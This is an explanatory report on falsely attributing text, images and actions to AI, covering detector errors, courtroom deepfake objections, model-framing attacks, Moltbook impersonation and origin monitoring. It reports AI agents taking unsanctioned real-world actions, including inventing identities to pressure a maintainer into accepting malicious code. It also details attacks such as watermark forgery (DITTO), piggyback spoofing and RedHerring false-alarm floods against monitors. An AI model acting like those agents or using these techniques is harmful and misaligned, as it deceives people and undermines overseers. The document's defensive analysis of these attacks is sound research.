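| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

The same detector can therefore be nearly useless in one class and fairly reliable in another. An instructor can't read a score of "98% AI-generated" as the probability of cheating without knowing how common AI use is in that class and how common the detector's makers assumed it to be. No score can justify complete certainty, since that would require an essay that no human could have written.

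A student's risk of a false accusation also grows over a degree. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human essays and its errors are independent, a student who honestly writes 20 essays has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. At a 5% rate, the chance is 64%. Real errors aren't independent, because a detector that misreads one of a student's essays is likely to misread others in the same style. Fewer students would therefore face an accusation than if errors were independent, but some would face several, and an instructor might mistake the repeated flags for confirmation.

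Some accusations have rested on weaker evidence than a detector's result. In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' final papers into ChatGPT, asked whether it had written them and withheld grades when it said yes. ChatGPT had no way to determine this, and the university later cleared several of the students. Professional writers face similar risks with fewer formal protections. Gizmodo reported in 2024 that freelancers had lost work after detectors flagged articles they said they had written themselves. In these accounts the tools were misused or wrong, and there is no sign that a third party altered anyone's writing.

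If a classmate had tampered with a shared draft, the instructor would see the same kind of high score, and rerunning the detector on the same file would reveal nothing new.

Questioning the student is more informative than running a detector. Schnell contrasts a detector with the judge in Alan Turing's imitation game, proposed in 1950. The judge exchanges written messages with unseen partners and tries to tell which is a machine. The judge can base each question on the last answer, while a detector has only a finished text. An instructor can likewise ask the student to explain the essay. A student who did the work can usually discuss it, although a nervous student may do badly and a well-prepared cheat may do well.

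### How courts treat claims that evidence is AI-made

Courts have more time and better procedures than a social media audience, but a claim of fakery can still be burdensome to answer. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) examines this problem at the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and similar offenses. Dashti uses "synthetic doubt" to mean an objection that digital evidence might be AI-generated or AI-manipulated. The ICC has not yet ruled on such an objection.

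The International Criminal Court will probably have to deal with claims that genuine videos are fake. Its 2017 arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud Al-Werfalli drew attention to the court's use of social media videos. Such videos often reach investigators as compressed copies with no metadata and an uncertain history. These flaws usually have innocent causes, but they give a defendant grounds to allege manipulation, and compression alone can cause a detector to flag a real video as fake.

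Raising an objection is far easier than answering it. Dashti notes that a full forensic examination may require the original device, records from the platform, specialist software and expert testimony. If judges demanded all this whenever someone mentioned deepfakes, they would lose evidence from witnesses who can't provide these things. But a poorly funded defendant might be unable to challenge a real forgery if judges ignored every objection that lacked proof.

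Dashti proposes a three-stage procedure. The party offering the evidence first gives a basic account of where it came from. The objector must then give a specific reason to doubt that particular item, beyond the fact that deepfakes exist. If the reason is good enough, the judges order a closer examination in proportion to the item's importance.

The main legal difficulty is that the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, forbids shifting the burden of proof to the accused. Dashti argues that the proposal complies because defendants would only need to give a reason for closer review, not prove that the item was fake. The prosecution would still have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Judges could also find a video unreliable and convict on other evidence.

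An attacker could induce a false positive to meet the requirement that an objection give a specific reason. Saying "this could be a deepfake" would not be enough, but saying "a detector gave this video a 97% probability of being AI-generated" might be. Dashti allows a detector's result to support an objection but insists that it is only context and can't decide whether evidence is authentic. Even so, triggering the review may be enough for an attacker who wants to cause delay or expense. Judges could make this tactic harder by asking which copy of the file the detector examined and requiring the objector to test the copy in evidence.

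The usual safeguards for digital evidence offer only partial protection. Investigators often store an exact fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and record everyone who handled it. Dashti points out that this shows the file hasn't changed since they collected it, but not that it was authentic to begin with. Someone who wants a genuine video flagged as machine-made can exploit this gap by altering a copy before investigators download it. The hash will then show only that the altered copy hasn't changed since the download.

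In the United States, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what its presenter claims. In 2025 the committee that drafts the rules considered a deepfake provision much like Dashti's proposal. It would have required an objector to produce evidence of fabrication first, and the other side then to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee held this draft in reserve.

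It did publish another draft, Rule 707, for comment in August 2025. The rule would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, which would presumably include a detector's score. Under the normal timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027, so in late 2026 federal judges still apply the older general rules.

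*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) compares claims of AI fakery in court to the "Trojan horse defence", in which a defendant blames malicious software for illegal files on a computer. Forensic examiners have developed ways to test that defense, particularly in child abuse cases, but little comparable work exists on allegations of deepfakes.

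The paper also discusses Scotland, where the crucial facts of a criminal case need support from a second, independent source. The same principle is useful for judging detector results anywhere. Two detectors that agree may not be independent, because changes designed to fool one image detector often fool others like it. A different kind of evidence, such as a witness, satellite images or another person's recording of the same event, would better corroborate a disputed video.

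## Framing a particular AI system

False attributions can harm AI developers as well as people. If a forged racist rant appears to come from a company's chatbot, customers may leave, regulators may start asking questions and researchers may misjudge how the model behaves. To do this kind of damage, an attacker has to convince people that a particular system produced the text, not just that some machine did.

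### From "a machine" to "this machine"

Most style detectors can't support the second claim, but model attribution tools are designed to identify the generator. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) trained a small network to recognize the low-level traces that each generator leaves in patches of an image. It was 98.9% accurate on a collection with 25 classes and 95.0% accurate on one with 27.

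A tool that can only choose from a fixed list will wrongly attribute an image to a listed company's model when the image came from a generator that isn't on the list. Livne and colleagues built a network that can also reject unfamiliar sources, which reduces this risk. But an attacker might imitate the traces that a listed generator leaves in its images. *SPRINT* (2025) assumes that an attacker can learn such fingerprints, so it bases its check on pixels chosen with a secret key.

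An accusation against a named model can be false in different ways:

| What happened | "A machine made this" | "This model made this" |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attributes a person's words to a model | False | False |
| Someone attributes one model's words to another | True | False |
| Someone changes a few words of a model's real output | Mostly true | Mostly true, but false of the words that matter |

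A false positive in the usual sense occurs only when a detector flags the person's words. In the other two cases, a detector that labels the text only as "AI-generated" is correct, and the damage comes from the name attached to the text.

### Copying another model's watermark

A watermark does point to a particular provider, but An, Park and colleagues (2025), in *DITTO*, showed how an attacker can make one model write with another model's watermark. Their method relies on an effect called radioactivity, in which a model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up the watermark. It has three steps:

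1. The attacker collects about 10,000 outputs from the watermarked model (the victim) and fine-tunes a small open model on them.
2. The attacker compares the small model's raw scores for each token before and after this training. Changes caused by the subject matter should mostly cancel out when averaged over many contexts, leaving an estimate of the watermark's effect. The estimate combines an average over all contexts with averages for contexts that end in the same tokens.
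3. The attacker takes the small model as it was before the training and adds the estimate to its raw scores as it writes:

new score = original score + α × estimated watermark effect

An and colleagues usually set α to 4.5. If the training raised the score of "garden" after "the" by 0.4, the attack would add 1.8, which multiplies the odds of "garden" by about six.

The attacker doesn't need access to the victim model's token probabilities or watermark detector, or any knowledge of how the watermark works. In the main tests, a Llama model with three billion parameters imitated one with eight billion, and a one-billion model imitated the three-billion one. The table shows the share of texts the watermark detector flagged at a nominal 1% false-positive rate.

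| Watermark and task | Victim | Real watermarked text | Forgeries | Attacker's model without the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list, book reports | 8B | 75% | 70% | 9% |
| Green-list, book reports | 3B | 79% | 99% | 8% |
| Green-list, creative writing | 8B | 82% | 93% or 76% | 14% |
| Green-list, creative writing | 3B | 68% | 86% | 11% |
| SynthID, creative writing | 8B | 98% | 84% | 6% |
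| SynthID, creative writing | 3B | 97% | 89% or 87% | 15% |
| SynthID, book reports | 8B | Not given | 13% | 9% |
| SynthID, book reports | 3B | Not given | 6% | 7% |

(Where a cell has two figures, the paper reports both for what appears to be the same test.)

The forgeries often triggered the detector about as reliably as the victim's own text did. However, the last column ranges from 6% to 15% when it should be close to 1%. The threshold was evidently too lenient for this kind of text, so a properly calibrated detector would probably flag fewer forgeries.

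An and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the method has a "universal ability" to imitate watermarks. Against SynthID's text watermark, it worked on creative writing but failed almost completely on book reports. It was also weaker when the imitating model and the victim came from different families. When the small Llama models imitated GPT-OSS 20B and Phi-4 14B, the detector flagged between 43% and 55% of the forgeries. Using 4,000 of the victim's outputs instead of 10,000 reduced one success rate from 70% to 49%.

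The evidence on text quality is limited too. The green-list forgeries had lower perplexity than the victim's real text in three of the four comparisons, and raising α strengthened the watermark without steadily raising perplexity. An and colleagues take this to mean that an attacker can strengthen the attack without clearly reducing quality. But repetitive text also has low perplexity, so low perplexity doesn't show that a reader would find the forgeries convincing.

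DITTO is better suited to framing a company than a student. The attacker's model writes new text, so it can't put the watermark on an existing essay without rewriting it. A propagandist who wants a fake news story to look like a rival's output can have the model write the story, although the experiments didn't include fake news. Tests that caught other forged watermarks might also catch DITTO's if the company could collect enough of the text.

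### Changing what a model said

An even easier attack starts with text that the targeted model really wrote. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) called this "piggyback spoofing" in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*. The attacker asks a watermarked model one question, edits the answer and presents the result as the model's own.

In one example, a watermarked Llama model wrote a short biography of Alan Turing. An edited version changed his birth year from 1912 to 1950, made him American and credited him with contributions to musicology. The detector scored both versions 5.98, well above the usual threshold of 4.

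Pang and colleagues automated the attack by asking GPT-4 to make a text inaccurate or reverse its meaning by changing fewer than three words. The prompts came from a set of 500, and 94.17% of the edited texts stayed above the threshold. The researchers read 100 of them and judged that 92 were fluent and either inaccurate or opposite in meaning to the original. Such a small edit could be dangerous in medical advice, for example if it deleted "not" from "do not take this with alcohol".

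In a separate test, the researchers inserted offensive words at random places in watermarked text. The median text was still detected as watermarked after insertions totaling more than 20% of its length, or 40 words in a 200-word answer (counting tokens as words). The median confidence of OpenAI's moderation model that the text violated OpenAI's policies rose from about 0.01 to above 0.8. Randomly inserted words look like tampering to a human reader, so small, fluent edits are the more realistic threat.

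These models and watermarks are old, but any watermark that survives light rewording has the same weakness, because its detector measures the text as a whole and can't identify which words someone changed.

### Screenshots and missing prompts

Many accusations against chatbots rest on a screenshot, with no detector involved. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in their own browser before capturing it, and image generators can now produce the entire screenshot. Notebookcheck describes a test of fake news images in which a model drew a whole desktop with an open browser window, which is harder to draw than a chat window. Including the desktop reportedly made the picture look more like a real screenshot.

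News outlets sometimes treat screenshots of a chatbot's replies as its testimony. NDTV's *Every Night They Kill Versions Of Me* reported that Claude had revealed its "darkest secret", based on a screenshot posted on X. The reply may well be real, since chatbots readily write dramatic answers to dramatic questions. But the screenshot doesn't prove that it is, or show what the user had asked for earlier.

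An exact quotation from a chatbot can mislead if the prompt is omitted. In January 2026 several news organizations reported that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had apologized for generating sexual images of minors. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) objected that a user had asked Grok to write an apology. Grok's words were unaltered, but without the request they looked like a spontaneous admission. An attacker can create the same kind of false impression deliberately by asking a chatbot to write a villain's speech and publishing only the speech.

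### People posting as AI agents

In late January 2026 a discussion site called Moltbook opened for AI agents, programs that use a language model to act on someone's behalf. People were only supposed to watch. Within days, posts about machine consciousness, a new religion and the end of humanity were spreading on other networks, and Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

People could easily post on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that anyone with an agent's access key could post in its name, and that 404 Media found an exposed system that let people post as any agent. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) notes that people could bypass the test meant to admit only agents, and records a burst of about 5,000 posts in one minute. The Daily Dot described an X user who showed how they had directed a bot to post a plan to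 "overthrow humanity". *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* reports that a hacker posed as Grok, which put Grok's reputation at risk as well as that of AI agents in general.

Some of the most famous material was written by humans or made up. According to Business Today (2026), MIT Technology Review found that a person posing as a bot had written a post shared by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) described an investigation of the three most viral screenshots about agents seeking private communication. Two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist.

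Li made the most direct attempt to measure human involvement. Moltbook's agents normally checked the site on a timer, so Li reasoned that automated accounts would post at regular intervals and accounts with a person stepping in would not. The measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Gaps between posts of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0.18, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours give 1.44. Li classified accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

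Li also traced six viral themes to the first account that posted about each, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous. The first account to post anti-human content had an ambiguous CoV of 0.88, but Li attributed the theme to people because its share of posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents.

There is good reason to doubt the 54.8% figure. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) found that 99 of the 100 busiest long-lasting accounts had irregular timing, although they were plainly automated. One of them had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions. The study counted comments as well as posts, while Li counted only posts, but it still shows that an account can have irregular timing without a person operating it.

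Zerhoudi and colleagues also report that on 5 February, in the middle of Li's two-week sample, Moltbook changed the timer from four hours to 30 minutes. An automated agent that posted at every check, with 36 four-hour gaps before the change and 240 half-hour gaps after it, would have a CoV of about 1.2. Li's method would therefore classify it as human-influenced even though no person had intervened.

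The shutdown is Li's main evidence that the method works, but the paper describes it inconsistently. In one passage, human-influenced accounts returned first, and in another, timer-driven agents resumed before their human operators. Li acknowledges having no posts of known origin to test the method on. The analysis also required at least five posts per account, which excluded 82% of accounts.

Nobody has reliably measured how much of the alarming content was written by people. Individual cases show that some of the best-known posts were not spontaneous machine behavior, but they can't be used to estimate a percentage. *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* quotes a view that the human share is "close to impossible to measure", because posts arrive through a software interface that doesn't reveal what produced them.

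The question also has no clear answer for many posts. Owners write files that set an agent's beliefs and personality, and they can suggest topics. Fortune (2026) quotes Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the site probably mixed human writing, AI writing and AI writing on subjects chosen by people. If an owner tells an agent to preach hatred of humanity, the resulting post is weak evidence of what the model would do without that instruction, even if the model wrote every word.

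This confusion can affect research as well as headlines. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that some content may come from humans imitating agents. But *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), published months after the impersonation became public, still describes the site as "populated exclusively by autonomous AI agents". Anyone who uses such data to study how hostile AI agents are could mistakenly attribute people's posts to models.

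### How a developer can answer

A company accused over something its model supposedly wrote can search its logs. If someone has edited a real answer, as in the attack by Pang and colleagues, the log will contain the original wording. But logs hold users' private conversations, so outsiders usually can't inspect them and have to trust the company, which benefits from denying the accusation. Developers have no complete logs for models that people run on their own computers.

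Finding a paragraph in a chatbot's logs doesn't prove that the chatbot composed it. An attacker can plant the paragraph by asking the chatbot to repeat it word for word, so the company that runs the chatbot would need to produce the request too.

If providers signed each prompt together with its answer, outsiders could check whether a quoted exchange was real. Pang and colleagues suggest combining watermarks with signatures to limit spoofing. But signed chats are rare, so an unsigned screenshot arouses no suspicion. Copying text out of a chat would also remove the signature, so a missing signature wouldn't prove that a quotation was invented.

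The remaining option is to run the model again on the same prompt, but this isn't decisive because chatbots usually choose each token partly at random. If a model gives the alleged answer once in 1,000 attempts, 100 attempts will miss it about 90% of the time. Removing the deliberate randomness isn't enough, because small differences in how computers order their arithmetic can change a token and everything after it. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model answered the same input 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and produced 80 different outputs.

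A provider can do much better if it recorded the seed, the number that determines the random choices. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The checker loads the same model with the same settings and seed.
2. The checker feeds it the prompt and the claimed answer in a single pass, which gives the model's probabilities at every position.
3. The checker uses the seed to work out which token the model would have chosen at each position, given the claimed text up to that point.
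4. The checker counts the positions where this differs from the claimed answer.

Because each position starts from the claimed text, one early difference doesn't affect every later comparison. The method in *DiFR* can detect from 300 tokens whether a provider secretly ran a compressed version of its model, with an AUROC above 0.999. Detecting a two-word edit is a different problem, because a few harmless mismatches are normal. Those should mostly occur where two tokens were nearly tied, so a checker could look for words that the model would have been very unlikely to choose.

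All this requires the exact model, the settings, the seed and the whole conversation, including any hidden instructions. For most commercial chatbots, only the developer has the model, and it may have retired that version. *Sable* (2026) describes a way to avoid taking the developer's word. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of model weights, and later supplies a mathematical proof that those weights produced a given answer from a given prompt, seed and settings. The proof also covers where the answer stops, so nobody can pass off part of an answer as the whole.

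Such a proof helps a user show that an answer really came from the chatbot. It is less useful to a developer accused over a fabricated answer, because the accuser can claim that the chatbot never supplied a proof. The accuser can also withhold the prompt or invent one, and without the true prompt, the developer may re-run the chatbot on a conversation that never happened.

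## Deliberate false alarms in AI oversight

Organizations can also misattribute work internally. Their AI agents write code, send messages and change files alongside employees, and when something goes wrong, someone has to find out whether an agent or a person caused it. An origin monitor is an oversight tool that checks whether an output or action came from an AI model, while a conduct monitor checks whether it is harmful or forbidden, whoever produced it.

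A conduct monitor should raise an alarm when a customer database is deleted, whether by an engineer or an AI agent. An origin monitor should flag the deletion only if an agent did it, and should also flag all of the agent's harmless work.

OpenAI runs a conduct monitor on its internal coding agents. According to AI News, it reviewed tens of millions of agent sessions in about five months. Around 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts, which went to human reviewers, and none raised the highest alert. Many of the moderate alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. The monitor covers only agents' sessions, so the origin of the material is already known. A monitor that checks whether work is human or machine-made is useful where the two arrive together.

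### Why origin matters

The right response to a failure depends on who caused it. If an agent wrote a faulty payment routine, engineers might check the model's other code or restrict the agent's permissions, but neither step would help if a person wrote it.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol with its cyber misuse filters disabled. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The maintainer could reject the code without knowing that an AI agent had written it, but to correct their models, Anthropic and OpenAI need to know which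 actions those models took.

Finding this out is harder when the agent belongs to someone else. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) describes the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations. It was not clear that OpenAI's agent was responsible until the two investigations connected. The attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI.

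### What a flag establishes

An organization without good records may try to infer origin from the item itself. The argument against relying on this has three steps:

1. The monitor infers origin from an item's style or from marks on it.
2. People can put that style or those marks on human work.
3. A flag therefore does not establish that a model produced the item.

The evidence for step 2 varies with the detector. Hidden characters made the simplest likelihood detectors flag nearly all human documents but had no effect on some other detectors. A flag can still be a good reason to investigate, as long as altered human work is rare.

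Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 human items and 50 model items. It catches 90% of the model items and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary human ones. Now suppose someone alters 500 of the human items so that the monitor flags 98% of them.

| | No altered items | 500 altered items |
|---|---|---|
| Model items flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Ordinary human items flagged | 100 | 95 |
| Altered human items flagged | 0 | 490 |
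| Total flags | 145 | 630 |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 7% |

If 500 human items were altered, reviewers would have to check about 14 flags to find one model item, up from about three. Altering just 150 would halve the share of correct flags. Making the monitor more accurate on ordinary work would hardly help, because even with no accidental false positives, only about 8% of flags would be correct with 500 altered items.

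If the organization believed every flag, it would blame the model for 585 things that people did. Engineers might then restrict or retrain the model for faults it did not have, while the people responsible carried on as before.

False attribution has already happened by accident. In spring 2026, Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, added the line "Co-Authored-by Copilot" to descriptions of code changes, even for programmers who had turned off its AI features. The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits* reports that the developer responsible admitted the mistake and promised to reverse the default setting. In *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, the mobile-phone standards body 3GPP arranged to correct one such description. Anyone who used that line to measure how much code Copilot wrote would have credited Copilot with human work.

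A person might also want to blame the model for their own actions. An employee who wrote an abusive message or harmful code could point to a flag and claim that "the AI did it". The law leaves room to dispute who is responsible. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and the EU's AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its delegated authority.

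Blaming an agent is a weaker excuse for the person who set it up because that person may have told it what to write, as may have happened on Moltbook.

### RedHerring: an attack on trust

False alarms can also make reviewers stop trusting a monitor. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) tests an attack designed to discredit an attack detector, a program that judges whether someone has tampered with a text to fool a classifier. In the imagined setting, a website's classifier sorts posts, the detector looks for tampering, and a human moderator examines whatever the detector flags. The attack is meant to set off the detector while the classifier still gives the right answer, so that the moderator concludes that the detector is faulty.

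The attacker can submit texts to both the classifier and the detector and see their labels and confidence scores. The attack finds the words that most affect the classifier's output and uses a language model to suggest words to insert beside them. It looks for insertions that trigger the detector without changing the classifier's label or the text's meaning.

Rusert tested three detectors (WDR, FGWS and UAPAD) on news stories and three collections of film reviews. The table shows the average share of texts that each detector flagged before and after the attack, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures for three classifiers per collection.

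| Texts | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 13% → 39% | 17% → 65% | 13% → 58% |
| IMDB reviews | 14% → 34% | 11% → 82% | 23% → 44% |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 34% → 88% | 16% → 86% | 25% → 74% |
| SST-2 reviews | 37% → 92% | 26% → 85% | 33% → 74% |

(The paper gives two figures for one FGWS result on Rotten Tomatoes, and the other would make the starting rate 21%. Its separate list of false-positive rates appears to show the increases rather than the final rates.)

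The classifiers' accuracy rose by an average of three to eight percentage points, because the attack avoids insertions that would cause misclassifications. The attack worked best on the short texts in Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2, which averaged about 20 words, compared with 215 in IMDB.

Calling these alarms false is debatable, since someone had tampered with the texts. Rusert counts them as false because the tampering did not fool the classifier. The alarms would be correct as reports that someone had altered the text, but not as reports that someone was trying to get past the classifier.

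Three people then read each text, along with the classifier's and detector's answers, and judged whether it had been attacked. They agreed with the detector on 41% of RedHerring texts, 67% of texts altered to fool the classifier and 87% of unaltered texts. Rusert interprets this as a loss of trust, but disagreeing with a detector when it is wrong is good judgment. The study did not test whether people who had seen many false alarms went on to ignore real ones.

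Retraining on RedHerring examples helped little, and WDR still wrongly flagged at least 83% of attacked Rotten Tomatoes reviews. A simple check of the classifier's confidence worked much better. It discounts alarms when the classifier is very confident, because ordinary attacks tend to lower that confidence while RedHerring leaves it high. With the confidence threshold at about 0.9, FGWS's false alarm rate on attacked news stories fell from 65% to 17%, close to the rate before the attack. Its detection rate for ordinary attacks also fell, from 97% to 89%.

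An attacker could try the same general strategy against AI monitors, flooding reviewers with pointless alarms until they ignore the monitor or the organization abandons it. The idea behind the defense also applies, because reviewers can compare an alarm with other evidence that should change if the alarm is real.

The percentages do not apply directly to AI oversight. Rusert's detectors checked for tampering, not AI authorship, and they already flagged 11% to 37% of untouched texts. The attack also required both programs' confidence scores. An outsider could rarely get these from a company's internal monitor, although an employee might.

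Reviewers would also have more trouble recognizing a false alarm about origin. A moderator can read a film review and confirm that the classifier was right to call it positive, but reading code rarely reveals whether a person wrote it. Reviewers might therefore keep trusting a misled origin monitor and blame the wrong party, which is a different failure from the one RedHerring aims for.

Attackers can also exploit false positives in conduct monitors. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrated attacks that make a chatbot's safety filter block legitimate requests. But these mistakes are easier to correct, because a reviewer can usually read a blocked request and judge whether it was harmful.

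No one appears to have published a test of induced false positives on a working origin monitor. The two-sided tests of text detectors measure how often altered human writing gets flagged, but they don't cover cases where reviewers can also consult an organization's records.

### Recording origin at the source

The main objection is to the argument's first step. An organization that runs a model can log each output when the model issues it, so it does not have to infer origin from style. Making human code look machine-made would not add an entry to that log.

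When GitHub's Copilot coding agent submits a code change, the record already names Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced that each change would also link to the full log of the agent's session. *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) then announced that the agent would digitally sign each change.

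The signature addresses the weakness that Visual Studio Code exposed, which is that anyone can type Copilot's name into the description of a code change. Signing the change as Copilot requires the agent's key. A missing signature is less informative than a valid one, because a person can copy code from a chatbot and submit it as their own.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that logs support attribution only if each entry is reliably bound to the agent that produced it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for identifiers that show which agent did what, for whom and with what authorization. It also calls for credentials that expire and that agents cannot transfer.

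*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes several ways to build such identifiers. One treats the agent like any other software service and adds its model, provider and version to its credentials. Another derives the agent's identity from the session of the user it works for, which would let someone reading a log tell the agent from the user and still see the link between them.

Systems for identifying AI agents are easiest to build within one organization. A commercial platform can issue identifiers to its own agents, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that agents people host themselves have no comparable issuer, and nobody can force them to carry identification. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to tell whether the proposed systems would work at scale.

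Chocron and colleagues propose tracing an unidentified agent through the logs of the company that hosts its model. An authorized investigator places a distinctive item, such as an invented reference code, where the agent will read it. The company then searches its logs from around that time to find the account whose session contains the item. A watermark can show which model wrote a text but not whose account was using it.

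When the agent's operator was not trying to hide, the search recovered every code planted in a conversation. Summarizing or transcribing content can destroy a code, so the researchers also tested combinations of five ordinary features, such as a caller's mood or a page's layout.

| Content and matching rule | Marked items found | Unmarked items wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, at least three of five features | 96.4% | 1.5% |
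| Web pages, at least four of five features | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web pages, all five features | 86.3% | 2.0% |

If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active during the search, a 1.5% error rate would produce about 150 false matches alongside the real one. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the results as a ranked list of candidates for further investigation. Even a correct match shows only that a session contained the planted content. Someone who pasted the same web page into a chatbot to ask about it could match too.

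### Copied text, shared accounts and mixed work

A model's log records its output, but not where the text went afterwards. If an employee copies a chatbot's paragraph into an email, the mail system records only that the employee sent it. The organization could search the chatbot's log for similar text, but someone could have planted a false match there by asking the chatbot to paraphrase a colleague's email, as with the student's essay.

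If an agent works through an employee's login, the log records everything either of them does under the employee's name. Recording the device instead may not help, because several agents can share one device and one agent can use several devices and sessions at once (*Agentic Communication Networks*, 2026).

People can also act through an agent's account, as some did on Moltbook. Li recounts that security researchers found roughly 17,000 human accounts behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. A log of account names would not have shown whether an agent or its owner wrote a post. A log recorded where the model generated its text could have shown this, but the companies running the models, not Moltbook, would have held it.

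Work that combines human and AI contributions may be the hardest limit to remove, because a single label does not describe it. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generates three-quarters of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers then review it. If a developer rewrites half of a generated function and introduces a bug, calling the function "AI-generated" does not explain the bug. Investigators would need a history of the individual edits.

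False alarms have a different effect when most work is machine-made. Suppose that 7,500 of 10,000 items come from a model and someone alters 5% of the human-made ones. With the same error rates as before, about 98% of flags would still be right. But a flag would add less information, since 75% of the items came from the model, and the people who made the 125 altered items would find it harder to convince anyone that the monitor was wrong.

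### Asking the model

An investigator without a log might ask the model whether it wrote a suspect text, but models have generally been poor at answering. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models on a set of texts to which each had contributed. Most were less than 90% accurate, which is the score a model could get by always answering no, and most rarely identified any text as their own. When asked which of the ten had written a text, the models performed close to chance.

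In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) found that how well models recognize their own text depends heavily on how the researcher asks. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models generally did better when choosing between two texts than when judging one alone, but an investigator will often have only one. When the researchers presented a single text as if it were the model's own earlier reply, and the other possible author was an equally capable model, every model's estimated accuracy was within five percentage points of chance.

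When models chose between two texts, they also tended to identify the one they rated higher as their own. The R² between their judgments of authorship and quality ranged from 0.61 to 0.89, where 1 would mean that one perfectly predicted the other. Most models still beat chance in the other formats when the competing model was equally capable, so they may have some ability to recognize their own work. Training three models to recognize their own writing generally improved their performance, but it also made them favor that writing when judging quality.

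The other texts in those tests came from AI models, so the results do not show how often a model would identify a human's work as its own. Its preference for good writing suggests that polished human text could be at particular risk of this.

A model's internal activity may be more revealing than its answers. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) compared models' summaries of 8,192 news articles with summaries written by people. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations distinguished the two well, even when the summaries were very short. But this method requires access to the model's internals, and the experiment did not include human summaries altered to look machine-made.

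*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests one way a model could recognize its own writing. Its experiments indicate that a model can sometimes tell text it intended to write from text someone inserted into its reply, by comparing the text with its earlier internal activity. This might help a model notice a false quotation during a conversation, but it would be much less useful for a file found weeks later, because the file would not contain that activity.

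## Showing that something is genuine

A clean result from a detector doesn't show that a photograph is genuine, because many fakes don't have the pattern, watermark or record the detector looks for. Young and colleagues point out that malicious content from open-source models will carry no disclosure.

Positive proof of origin is evidence that connects an artifact to the person or device that made it, such as a camera's signature or the dated drafts of an essay. It helps against a false flag because it doesn't depend on how a detector classifies the artifact. If a photographer defends a disputed picture with results from three detectors that pass it, the accuser can still argue about which detector to trust. A signed original is harder to dismiss, because the accuser has to explain how a camera signed a generated picture.

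### Signing at capture

A camera that follows the C2PA standard creates this evidence when it saves a picture:

1. It computes a hash, the exact fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It writes a manifest containing the hash and some statements about the picture, such as the camera model, date and time.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.

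Validation software later checks that the signer is on a trusted list, that the signature is valid and that the file still has the same hash. If all three checks pass, nobody has changed the picture since the camera signed it. Brightening one pixel by one level would change the hash, so an attacker can't make the tiny changes that fool detectors without failing validation. The attacker can still circulate an altered copy without its manifest, but the photographer can then produce the signed original for comparison. Google, Nikon, Leica and Canon have released devices that can sign pictures this way.

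The signature doesn't show that the scene was what it appears to be. The camera will sign an accurate record of an arrest staged by actors, or of a screen showing a generated picture.

Someone who steals a signing key can pass off a generated picture as a photograph. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who strips the marks from the picture, takes a screen capture and signs it with a stolen certificate, adding a claim that a camera took it. Validation software will detect this only if someone has reported the theft and the trusted list is up to date.

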